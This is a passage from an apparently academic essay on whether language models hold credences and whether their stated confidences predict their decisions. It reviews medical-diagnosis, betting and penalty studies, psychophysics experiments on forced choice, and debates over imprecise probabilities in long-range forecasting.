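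Neither method identifies a subject who is undecided but answers each question by picking one function at random from the representor. This subject's choices would decline as steadily as those of the model with shifting opinions, and if the subject reports only that function's answer, it will never say "Depends".

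## Do elicited confidences guide what a model does?

A model could answer every comparison from one stable ordering and still ignore that ordering when making decisions. A researcher would then learn little from its answers beyond how it responds to questions about confidence. Whether the ordering counts as a state of belief depends partly on what other behavior it explains.

### What it would take for a model to have credences

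In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what researchers mean when they call a model 80% confident, whether models have credences, and whether current methods measure them.

They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model mean it literally. "Confidence" can't be shorthand for next-token probability, because researchers also attribute confidence in claims about films or chemistry. Nor does it just mean that the model produces useful, well-calibrated numbers, because researchers say they want honest models, and some point out that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

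Keeling and Street find it plausible that such credences exist but consider the evidence inconclusive. They mean real internal states that help cause behaviour, rather than numbers an economist derives from choices. The best evidence comes from probes, small separate networks that read a model's internal activity and predict better than chance whether the sentence the model is processing is true. But a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might only mark sentences as true or false, without degrees of confidence.

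Keeling and Street are most sceptical about measurement. A stated confidence is sampled at random from several the model could have given. The frequency of an answer over many runs depends on the temperature, which the researcher chooses. The token probability of "Yes" leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", and a researcher who adds those still has to decide how to count "probably". Rewording the question changes all these figures. Keeling and Street think that sampling at the temperature used in training would remove some of the distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make answer frequencies reliably reflect credences.

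Pairwise comparisons avoid some of these problems. Suppose a model answers without reasoning first and, at a temperature of 1, gives "A" a probability of 80% and "B" 20%. The probability of "A" is 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at 2. Temperature changes how strong the preference looks but never its direction. Offering only two options also removes the difficulty with "probably". But rewording can still reverse a close comparison, and the missing mechanism is as much a problem for comparisons as for ratings.

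Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject choices between bets as a way to compare a model's confidence in two claims, because a language model can't receive the prize and might not care about it. They propose looking inside the model instead, for a representation that marks sentences as true or false. The more fully a representation meets four criteria, the more belief-like it is:

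- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it is consistent across rewordings and logically related sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works in every subject.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

No single criterion is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had selected for accuracy on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is also insufficient, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a representation of what is true. To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher can alter it and see whether the model does worse. For example, if the model recommends a newspaper for the rain after the researcher makes it represent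 "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it was probably relying on that representation.

Three of the criteria carry over easily to an ordering. Accuracy becomes discrimination, coherence becomes Scott's condition, and uniformity means that the model ranks a chemistry answer against a legal one on the same basis as it ranks two chemistry answers. A researcher can check all three using comparisons and an answer key. To check the use criterion, the researcher has to observe the model doing something other than comparing.

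### Testing for use from the outside

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test something close to the use criterion without looking inside the model. Their method has three steps:

1. They describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that the patient has a certain condition.
2. In a fresh context, they give the same description and ask for a decision.
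3. They compare both answers with the patient's actual condition, which the model never sees.

If the reported probability is the belief behind a model's decisions, the decisions should carry no information about the outcome beyond what the reports carry. Suppose a model reports a 0.30 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. The reports are perfectly calibrated. But if the model also diagnoses illness in 40 of these patients, of whom 20 are ill, while only 10 of the other 60 are, its decisions separate a group with a 50% risk from a group with a 17% risk. The decisions therefore draw on information that the reports leave out.

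The other condition is that decisions shift steadily as the reported probability rises. With two possible diagnoses, the share of patients the model diagnoses as ill should move in only one direction. If the model can also defer, a computer divides the reports into five bands and searches for the relative values of the three options that make the smallest shift between neighbouring bands as large as possible. A positive result means the decisions move with the reports at every step where they change at all. A result of zero allows steps with no movement in the right direction, and a negative result means no set of values makes the decisions fit the pattern.

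Yamin and colleagues don't need to assume that a model has a particular goal, as economists usually do when they elicit beliefs from people (for example, that people want more money). A model may value caution or dislike deferring, but if its preferences depend only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, two patients with the same probability of illness are equivalent to it. It will choose each option as often for one as for the other, and any remaining variation is random and can't help predict who is ill. This argument also covers agents who choose with some randomness or are averse to losses. Yamin and colleagues do have to exclude preferences that depend directly on the patient's description. Otherwise one could explain any pattern of decisions without beliefs, for example by saying that the model prefers to diagnose illness in people over 50.

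Both tests assume so little that a model could pass them even if it diagnosed illness less often when illness was more likely, since that behavior would fit an agent who prefers to be wrong.

Yamin and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold, the data match those of some nearly rational agent who holds the reported belief. But other agents could produce the same data. An agent that reports random numbers and decides at random meets the first condition, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could meet both. A model that always exaggerates could also meet both, because for a yes-or-no outcome the conditions depend only on the order of the reports. If the model reported every credence of 0.2 as 0.6 and every credence of 0.5 as 0.9, the reports would still sort the patients into the same groups in the same order.

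Whether a model meets the first condition also depends partly on the quality of its reports. A model that reported the true probability for every patient would meet the condition no matter how it made its decisions, because nothing in the description could improve on that probability. A model that always acts on its credence will fail the condition if its reports are noisy. When it reports 0.30, for example, its credence might be 0.20 for some patients and 0.40 for others, and its decisions help to show which.

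### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real patient data. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used probability models built by an expert in paediatric medicine. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. In the decision prompt, they first asked whether the model could decide, which allowed it to defer. They then asked, "If you had to make a decision, what would it be?", so it still had to name a diagnosis.

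All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see how much these failures mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the outcome from the report alone and another to predict it from the report and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error, along with the monotonicity result, both averaged over the four tasks. The last two columns show how much the reports changed when the model was told in the prompt that they would be scored by squared error, and how much they varied between repetitions of the ordinary prompt.

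| Model | Error reduction from adding the decision | Monotonicity result | Change in reports when scored | Ordinary variation in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models, and the averages support this. Heart disease is an exception, with a reduction of 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the failures may come from noise, since reports on the same patient typically varied by about 0.10. As expected, recalibrating the reports did not help, because it adds no information to them.

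The monotonicity results were better. Nine combinations were strictly monotone, six were consistent with weak monotonicity, and one, Llama on fever, slightly violated it. Llama's decisions on crying infants had the highest monotonicity result, 0.266, but by one measure they also contained the most information missing from its reports. A model's reports can therefore vary with its decisions while omitting much of the information it uses to make them.

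Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' reported probabilities were consistent with each other. If a patient's description leaves out some attribute, the probability of diabetes should equal the average of the probabilities for each possible value of that attribute, weighted by how likely each value is. The models' reports usually missed this average by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and the models that did well on the decision tests were not reliably more consistent.

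### Betting, searching and backing down

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues found larger gaps between confidence and action. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models in three settings.

The first was a betting market. In a warm-up, each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin, with the market probability of heads set at 25% or 75%. Every model except Gemma 2 9B bet on the right side each time, so most of them understood the task. Pal and colleagues then used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They elicited each model's confidence that an event would happen, showed it the market probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Someone with a credence of 0.70 in an event should bet on it if the market probability is 0.60.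 They should stake the full $100 to maximise their expected winnings, or $25 to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. If the market probability is 0.80, they should bet against the event, even though they think it is likely.

Choosing a side therefore means comparing the event with a known chance, much as a question in the lottery method does. No model backed the side implied by its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually backed the other side. Each model's choice of side correlated at about 0.9 between the two goals, so the bets were not random.

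Seeing the market's probability may have changed the models' credences, which would make this a weaker test than Yamin and colleagues' test, which used identical descriptions. But a bettor whose probability falls from 0.70 towards a market figure of 0.60 should bet less on the event, or not at all, and has reason to bet against it only if their probability falls below 0.60. Noise explains some reversals when the two figures are close, but it doesn't explain well the many bets against events in which a model had expressed high confidence.

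In the second setting, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that they were told was reliable, but only if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's confidence and how often it answered without searching, without assuming a confidence level below which a model should count as unsure. The correlation is 1 if searches never become more common as confidence rises. The correlations were mostly positive but moderate, and they were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities.

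In the third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and Pal and colleagues recorded whether the model kept its answer. Confidence again had a moderate positive correlation with keeping the answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, and the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. Across the three settings, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. These figures are very uncertain because, with seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

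### Raising the cost of a wrong answer

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and declining to answer would score zero. A model with confidence c gains on average by answering if c is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.50 when λ is 1, 0.91 when it is 10 and 0.99 when it is 100.

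As the penalty rose, the models' rate of declining and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the one the model's stated confidence implied. At penalties of 10 or more, the share of decisions that matched ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. But when Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves, every model lost fewer points. GPT-5-nano's average score, as a fraction of the maximum penalty, improved from −0.69 to almost zero.

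The matching rate is a poor way to rank the models, because a model that gave 100% confidence on every question and answered them all would score 100%. But the rise in points is good evidence that the stated confidences contained useful information the models weren't acting on. The rise doesn't show that the models ignored the order of their confidences, because when a model answers almost everything, researchers have few chances to see which questions it would drop first.

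### One degree of belief behind many answers

A more recent study, Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), found much closer agreement between confidence and action. Its standard comes from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if assuming so predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder don't endorse this view, which is less demanding than Keeling and Street's requirement of internal states that cause behaviour.

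Nine models received 500 cases in each of three areas. They judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the claim was, as a number, as a range and in words, and 13 asked for a decision. Some decision prompts described the same problem in different ways. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was at least one in three, offered a bet that gained two points if the claim was true and lost one if it was false, or told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. A model that maximises expected value should make the same decision in all three.

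Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case had one hidden degree of belief, which every answer reflected with some noise. This assumption allows for the noisy reports that could make a model fail Yamin and colleagues' first test. They estimated the belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden quantity made the predictions no better. For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability was over 90% as good as all the other answers together. Once Smolin and Wilder accounted for the estimated belief, the capable models' decisions added little information about the truth.

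A sceptic could say that the hidden quantity only measures how ill a patient seems from the description, and that the model works it out anew for each prompt. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model could have estimated a probability in its reasoning each time and then applied the rule it was given. An interpretationist would call that a belief, but it would still be unclear whether a lasting state inside the model causes the answers, which is Keeling and Street's question.

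These results don't directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues. Smolin and Wilder's best results come from newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and their models judged outside events instead of their own answers. Their rules also required models to act at probabilities of 5% to 33%, whereas Wang and colleagues' heavy penalties required models to hold back unless they were at least 91% sure. A strong tendency to answer would do more damage under those penalties.

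Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief depends partly on the reasoning it produces. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities reported for a case came from differences in the reasoning. The reported probabilities usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A researcher who wants to know what a model will do in a particular conversation should therefore ask for its probability in a copy of that conversation, since a fresh context may produce a different belief.

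### Testing an ordering

The less capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study behaved as if their confidences had an order but no fixed scale. One hidden quantity still explained some of their answers, but the level of it at which they switched from declining to acting depended on the wording and was often higher when the decision was a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these beliefs are "not necessarily held directly in terms of probabilities". They set their own scale by assuming that a model's reported probabilities match its hidden belief on average.

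Several of the tests above would work for an ordering with little change. Yamin and colleagues' two conditions depend only on order when the outcome is yes or no, so a researcher could replace the reported probabilities with Bradley–Terry scores. Pal and colleagues' rank correlations also use only the order of the confidences. The penalty test can't be adapted in the same way, because an ordering doesn't show which answers are more than 91% likely to be right. A researcher could check only whether the answers a model withholds rank below those it gives.

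All of these studies obtained their orderings by asking about one item at a time. Nobody seems to have run such tests on an ordering elicited through pairwise comparisons. A researcher could show a model two of its own answers and ask which it is more confident in. In a separate context, the model would see the same two answers and be allowed to check only one, with an equal penalty for either being wrong. If the ordering guides its decisions, the model should check the answer it was less confident in. A habit of picking the first option, or the more familiar topic, would not produce this pattern, because the two tasks call for opposite picks.

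With an answer key, the researcher could also test whether the ordering captures all the information behind the model's decisions. If so, then among pairs with the same gap in confidence scores, the model's choice of which answer to check shouldn't help predict which one is wrong. If the choice does help, the model may be using information that its comparisons don't reveal, or the scores may be noisy. More comparisons would reduce that noise. Without an answer key, the researcher could test only whether decisions follow the ordering.

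Answers to forced comparisons can also disagree without anyone acting against a belief. Carl can't rank his claim against a lottery with 55 winning tickets out of 100, so he may pick the claim when asked which is likelier and the lottery when asked which to bet on. A fair test would therefore first use sweetening or a "cannot say" option to find the pairs that a model doesn't rank, and count disagreements only on the other pairs.

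## When does a forced ordering carry information?

A person who notices no difference between two options may still pick the right one more often than chance. Forced picks can therefore contain information even about pairs that a subject can't rank. They can also reflect only habit, so a researcher needs ways to tell informative picks from habitual ones.

### Guessing with no confidence

Many 19th-century psychologists believed that two sensations must differ by some minimum before anyone can tell them apart. If so, people comparing pressures that differ by less than that minimum should be wrong as often as right. Peirce and Jastrow tested this on themselves in *On Small Differences in Sensation*, presented in 1884.

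A modified post-office scale pressed on the subject's fingertip. The operator either added a small weight to a one-kilogram load and then removed it, or did the reverse, and the subject had to say which. The operator used a shuffled pack of 25 cards, 12 of one colour and 13 of the other, to decide the order, and a screen hid the operator's movements. The subject also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

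| Subject and added weights | Judgements rated 0 | Right when rated 0 | Standard errors above 50% | Right when rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, 15 to 60 g | 706 | 62% | 6.2 | 82% |
| Jastrow, 15 to 60 g | 1,123 | 70% | 13.2 | 84% |
| Jastrow, 5 to 20 g | 1,560 | 67% | 13.1 | 86% |

These guesses are far more accurate than chance, but psychologists still dispute whether Peirce and Jastrow perceived the differences unconsciously. *New methods, old questions*, a 2025 review, explains that the answer depends on the definition of awareness. Some researchers accept people's reports that they were unaware, while others count any accuracy above chance as a sign of awareness.

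Peirce and Jastrow wrote that a rating of 0 meant only that the subject had noticed no preference while paying as much attention as was convenient. Jastrow's use of the scale also drifted. When he moved to the lighter weights, his judgements became more accurate but his confidence fell sharply, because the 60-gram difference was no longer fresh in his memory.

Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, cites the experiment as an early use of a misleading method, in which researchers collect awareness ratings and then analyse only the cases rated zero. Every rating contains some error, so in some of these cases the person was slightly aware but gave too low a rating. Shanks simulated 200 people whose performance averaged about 100 and correlated only weakly with their awareness scores. Those who scored zero or below on awareness still averaged 64 on performance, and Shanks argues that such results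 arise from the statistics alone.

This criticism weakens the claim that the guesses were unconscious, but it doesn't affect their accuracy. An elicitor gains the same information whether the subject was unaware of a leaning or merely failed to report it.

A subject can also beat chance by exploiting the way the questions are arranged. Peirce and Jastrow noticed that in later sessions Jastrow had unconsciously kept count of how often each order had come up, and had answered accordingly. Such a count helps late in a pack. Someone who felt nothing but kept a perfect count through 12 red and 12 black cards would be right about 61% of the time. Jastrow had only his own impressions to count, so he probably gained much less. A language model could similarly exploit the arrangement if the right answer came first more often than second.

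### What 60% right shows

Suppose a subject makes 200 forced choices, each with one right answer out of two, and gets 120 right. Random guessing would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. The subject's score is therefore 20/7.07, or about 2.8, standard deviations above chance. Random guessing would produce a score at least this high about three times in 1,000.

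The result is good evidence that the choices respond to the truth. It doesn't show that the subject has a precise credence, because very different subjects could all get 120 right:

- One has a credence of exactly 0.60 in every answer it picks, and is well calibrated.
- One knows the answers to 40 of the questions and tosses a coin for the other 160.
- One can't rank the options in any of the pairs, but picks on a hunch that happens to be right 60% of the time.

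The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent, which is rarely true when the same items appear in many comparisons. Twenty items make 190 pairs. A subject who ranked the items consistently but at random would get 95 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of 15, compared with 7 if the choices were independent. Getting 60% right would then be only 1.2 standard deviations above chance. A researcher can avoid this mistake by shuffling the ranking thousands of times and counting how often a shuffled ranking does at least as well as the real one.

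### Comparing confidence in two decisions

Psychologists also use a method called confidence forced choice, in which the subject makes two perceptual decisions and then says which is more likely to be correct. *Confidence Forced-Choice and Other Metaperceptual Tasks* (Mamassian, 2020) lists as one benefit that the method disregards confidence biases. A timid person and a boastful one may rate their confidence in the same two decisions very differently but still agree on which is more likely to be correct.

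Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, used the method to test for perception without awareness. Nine people saw two brief displays, one with a faint striped patch tilted left or right and one with no patch. They judged the tilt in both and said which judgement they were more confident in. If people could perceive the tilt without awareness, they would judge it more accurately than chance but be no more confident in that judgement than in their guess about the blank display.

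Peters and Lau found no sign of this. As soon as people could judge the tilt better than chance, they also chose the display with the patch more often than the blank one. When they were right about the tilt 75% of the time, they chose that display 69% of the time. Even an ideal observer would show such a gap, because noise from both displays affects the comparison. The experiment suggests that comparisons can detect faint leanings that people might rate as zero.

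People can also compare their confidence across different tasks. De Gardelle and Mamassian (2014), in *Does Confidence Use a Common Currency Across Two Visual Tasks?*, had people judge the orientation of striped patches and the fineness of their stripes. Participants compared their confidence as well between the two tasks as within one.

De Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian (2016), in *Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition*, extended this to hearing. Twenty-four people judged whether one patch was rotated clockwise from another, and whether one tone was higher than another. The experiment adjusted the difficulty to keep them right about 80% of the time. In both tasks, people were more sensitive to small differences on the trials they had picked as the ones they were more confident about, and it made no significant difference whether they had compared trials within one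 task or across the two. De Gardelle and colleagues excluded four people, one of whom had favoured hearing in 86% of the comparisons across tasks, so that person's choices mostly showed which sense they trusted more.

Such comparisons can carry only modest information. In *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, people searched two displays for a target. They were right 64% of the time on the display they felt more confident about and 58% of the time on the other. If errors on the two displays were independent, people were more confident in the right answer in about 56% of the pairs with only one right answer.

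Confidence can also track consistency rather than accuracy. Mamassian and de Gardelle (2022), in *Modeling Perceptual Confidence and the Confidence Forced-Choice Paradigm*, define it as a person's estimate of how likely they would be to make the same decision again, so someone under an illusion may be consistently wrong and still confident. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* tested this by showing people stimuli that distorted how they saw the next stimulus. Their confidence followed what they reported seeing rather than what was on the screen. A language model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question might likewise rank that answer near the top when ordering answers by confidence.

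### The argument from forecasting

Gregory Lewis, who argues against imprecise probabilities in forecasting, points out that precise forecasts of world events do better than chance. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, do much better. Friedman and colleagues (2018) found that rounding good forecasters' estimates made the estimates less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information.

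DiGiovanni replies that beating chance doesn't show that precise forecasts are better than imprecise ones, because an imprecise forecast is not a number chosen at random. Carl, whose probabilities for "a pause would lower the risk" run from 0.45 to 0.65, might say 0.58 if he had to name a figure. A long record of such figures could beat chance even if his beliefs remained intervals. Friedman and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that forecasters who reported only broad ranges would withhold useful information. DiGiovanni grants this for the sake of argument, but denies that it supports precise credences about the distant future.

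One reason is that the evidence supports only limited precision. Rounding a credence worsens its expected Brier score by the square of the rounding error, so rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points worsens the score by about 0.0008 per forecast on average. Even if every digit of the original credences was accurate, detecting this loss at two standard errors would take about 4,800 independent forecasts of events with probabilities near 50%, and detecting the loss from rounding to the nearest percentage point would take about 480,000. A tournament can show that some extra precision helps, but it can't establish the value of many decimal places, even though decisions about rare catastrophes may depend on the third decimal place.

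DiGiovanni also questions whether skill at forecasting elections and wars transfers to the distant future. Nobody has scored forecasts about how today's actions affect a civilisation with superintelligent AI, and those effects involve long, unprecedented chains of causes. Small uncertainties about each step also compound. If an outcome requires five steps, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 given the earlier steps, its probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.08.

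Intuitions may also be systematically biased in an unfamiliar field. DiGiovanni claims that people may be unable to weigh the reasons for trusting their intuitions against the reasons for suspicion, but doesn't claim that the intuitions are worse than chance overall. This is a serious problem for an elicitor without an answer key, because a subject who is right 40% of the time is as informative as one who is right 60% of the time only to someone who knows to reverse the picks.

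### One-shot guesses and feedback

Two essays written for a 2026 competition on the Effective Altruism Forum are relevant to the value of forced guesses. The competition invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument that people have no impartial altruistic reason to favour one action over another, because they understand the long-run consequences too poorly to compare them.

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, entered a set of simulations that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had designed and written up. In one, an agent chooses once between two actions, and whatever one action would gain the other would lose. The agent has no relevant evidence and never learns the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess earned an average of 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002, and tossing a coin also earned 0.001.

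The simulation produces this result because it draws each guess independently of the truth. Real guesses may correlate with the truth. If the guess and the true value both follow normal distributions with a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is about 0.80ρ standard deviations of the true value. Guesses that name the better action 60% of the time have a correlation of about 0.31, and would gain about 0.25 standard deviations on average. This correlation therefore has to be measured to know whether a forced guess beats a coin flip.

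Another simulation in *The Learning Trap* gives agents feedback. They choose 500 times among ten projects of unknown value and a safe option worth nothing, and see a noisy result whenever they try a project. An agent with precise credences earned about 661 on average. An agent with interval credences that picked at random among its permissible options earned about 670, which is statistically indistinguishable. An agent with the same intervals that took the safe option whenever it was undecided earned nothing, because it never tried a project and so never learned. The random picker did well without treating its picks as beliefs, because it learned from the feedback which projects to keep.

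The essay concludes that people facing deep uncertainty should explore, because acting makes them aware of new considerations. DiGiovanni replied that finding some new considerations is much easier than finding all the ones that determine whether an action does more good than harm, and denied having recommended inaction.

### Using a forced number without believing it

Elliott Thornley's essay, which won first prize in the competition (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026), describes a use for "forced-to-say-a-number" credences that doesn't require anyone to believe them.

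Suppose someone has no idea whether X is true, and their probabilities for X range from below 0.01 to above 0.99. They must choose between a gamble that saves 100 lives if X is true, a gamble that saves 100 lives if X is false, and saving one life for certain. Maximality permits saving one life, because neither gamble is better under every probability function. But saving one life isn't the best of the three options under any of them. Under every function, tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives in expectation, which is better than saving one for certain.

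Thornley generalises this using a known theorem. If there are finitely many options and the representor is closed and convex, then any option that is not best on any function in the representor is worse, on every function, than some random mixture of the others. If an option is uniquely best on at least one function, no alternative is better on every function. Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose the first kind of option and permissible to choose the second.

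A forced answer helps to find a defensible option. If Carl says 0.58 when forced to answer, supporting a pause has an expected value of +0.16 with the earlier payoffs of +1 and −1. Supporting it is therefore defensible, because it is uniquely best on that function. But opposing it is uniquely best at 0.45, so that is defensible too, and the forced answer doesn't show which option is right. The method also requires the forced answers to come from a single function in the subject's representor. They may not if the subject compares events by their lowest probabilities.

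The judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, were impressed by the argument but did not significantly change their minds, and they withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000. Clifton's main doubt was that being best on one function is very weak support for an option, since the same option may look terrible on another. He was reluctant to let such support override other moral considerations.

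Clifton also doubted that someone who prefers neither of two gambles to a third option must prefer a coin toss between the gambles to that option. Any such preference would disappear once the coin landed. Finally, he questioned whether people can tell which options are best according to some function. Thornley had suggested that a $5 donation could be ruled out if no amount of reflection would show it to be better than both a donation one cent smaller and a donation one cent larger. A reader objected that the three donations might tie for best, and Thornley accepted that the test fails.

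### Testing a language model's ordering

The experiments and arguments above suggest five conditions to check before treating a language model's forced ordering as informative. The table shows how much of each check is still possible when nobody knows the right answers.

| Condition | What a researcher can still check without the answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on scored questions of the same kind | Only whether the ordering is logically consistent |
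| Stability under reordering and rewording | Everything |
| The right response to added evidence | The direction of the response, if people agree on what the evidence supports |
| No systematic tie-breaking rule | Whether surface features predict the picks, but not whether those features track the truth |
| Grounds for transfer | How accuracy changes as scored questions become more remote |

To test accuracy, a researcher can adapt Peirce and Jastrow's experiment. The model first compares pairs of claims and may answer "cannot say". In fresh contexts, it must then choose between the claims in each pair it declined to rank, and the researcher scores those choices. Following Shanks's warning, the researcher should offer "cannot say" several times and keep only the pairs on which the model nearly always uses it. Claims about events after the model's training data ended are best, because the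 model can't have memorised the outcomes. The scored questions should also closely match the target questions, since the gains from relative confidence varied widely by subject.

Without an answer key, the researcher can still check whether the model ever ranks a claim as more likely than one of its logical consequences. Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on similar text may share errors.

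Stability is easy to measure by swapping the order of the claims, rewording the question and repeating it in fresh contexts. But unstable picks can still be informative. If a model picks the right one of two claims 60% of the time, with independent errors, two of its picks will agree only 52% of the time, but the majority of 25 picks will be right about 85% of the time. Taking the majority doesn't help if the same misconception causes the error every time. If the picks reverse whenever the order or wording changes, as models' choices sometimes do, the form of the question is determining the answer.

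In a more demanding test, the researcher adds evidence of known strength, such as a reliable report that is three times as likely if X is true as if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.50 in X should move to 0.75, and their matching probability should move with it. Carl's interval should move from 0.45–0.65 to 0.71–0.85. Before the report, he couldn't rank X against a lottery with 55 winning tickets out of 100, but now he should choose X every time. Much weaker evidence might leave him undecided, as in the sweetening tests, so failing to react to it isn't necessarily an error.

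The researcher should also add a report of similar length that mentions X but is equally likely whether or not X is true. If the model moves towards X as much as it did after the evidence, it is responding to the mention of X and not to the evidence. This check doesn't require anyone to know whether X is true, but it requires agreement on which way the evidence points, and people often dispute that for claims about the distant future.

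People commonly use tie-breaking rules. *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* found that almost half of its observers accounted for uncertainty in what they saw, while a similar number relied on simple cues in the stimulus. A 2025 study, *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence*, reports a bias towards evidence that fits long-standing expectations. Researchers can test whether position, length, familiar wording or an optimistic tone predicts a language model's picks.

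A rule such as picking the more familiar claim may be accurate on one set of questions and useless on another. Suppose a model always follows this rule, and the more familiar claim is true in 120 of 200 test pairs. The model scores 60%, 2.8 standard errors above chance, without weighing the claims. On a balanced set, where the more familiar claim is true half the time, it scores 50%. When nobody knows the answers, the researcher can't build a balanced set and can only report how well familiarity predicts the model's picks.

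Transfer is the hardest condition to check. A researcher can score the model on events one month, six months and a year after its training data ended to see how quickly its accuracy declines. The researcher can also hold out whole subjects and test whether a rule for converting scores into probabilities still works on them. If accuracy falls to chance within a year, the model's ordering of claims about the next century deserves little trust. If accuracy stays high, that is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model would be accurate about events a century away. The researcher would also need a reason to think the distant claims depend on causes the model has handled correctly in scored cases.
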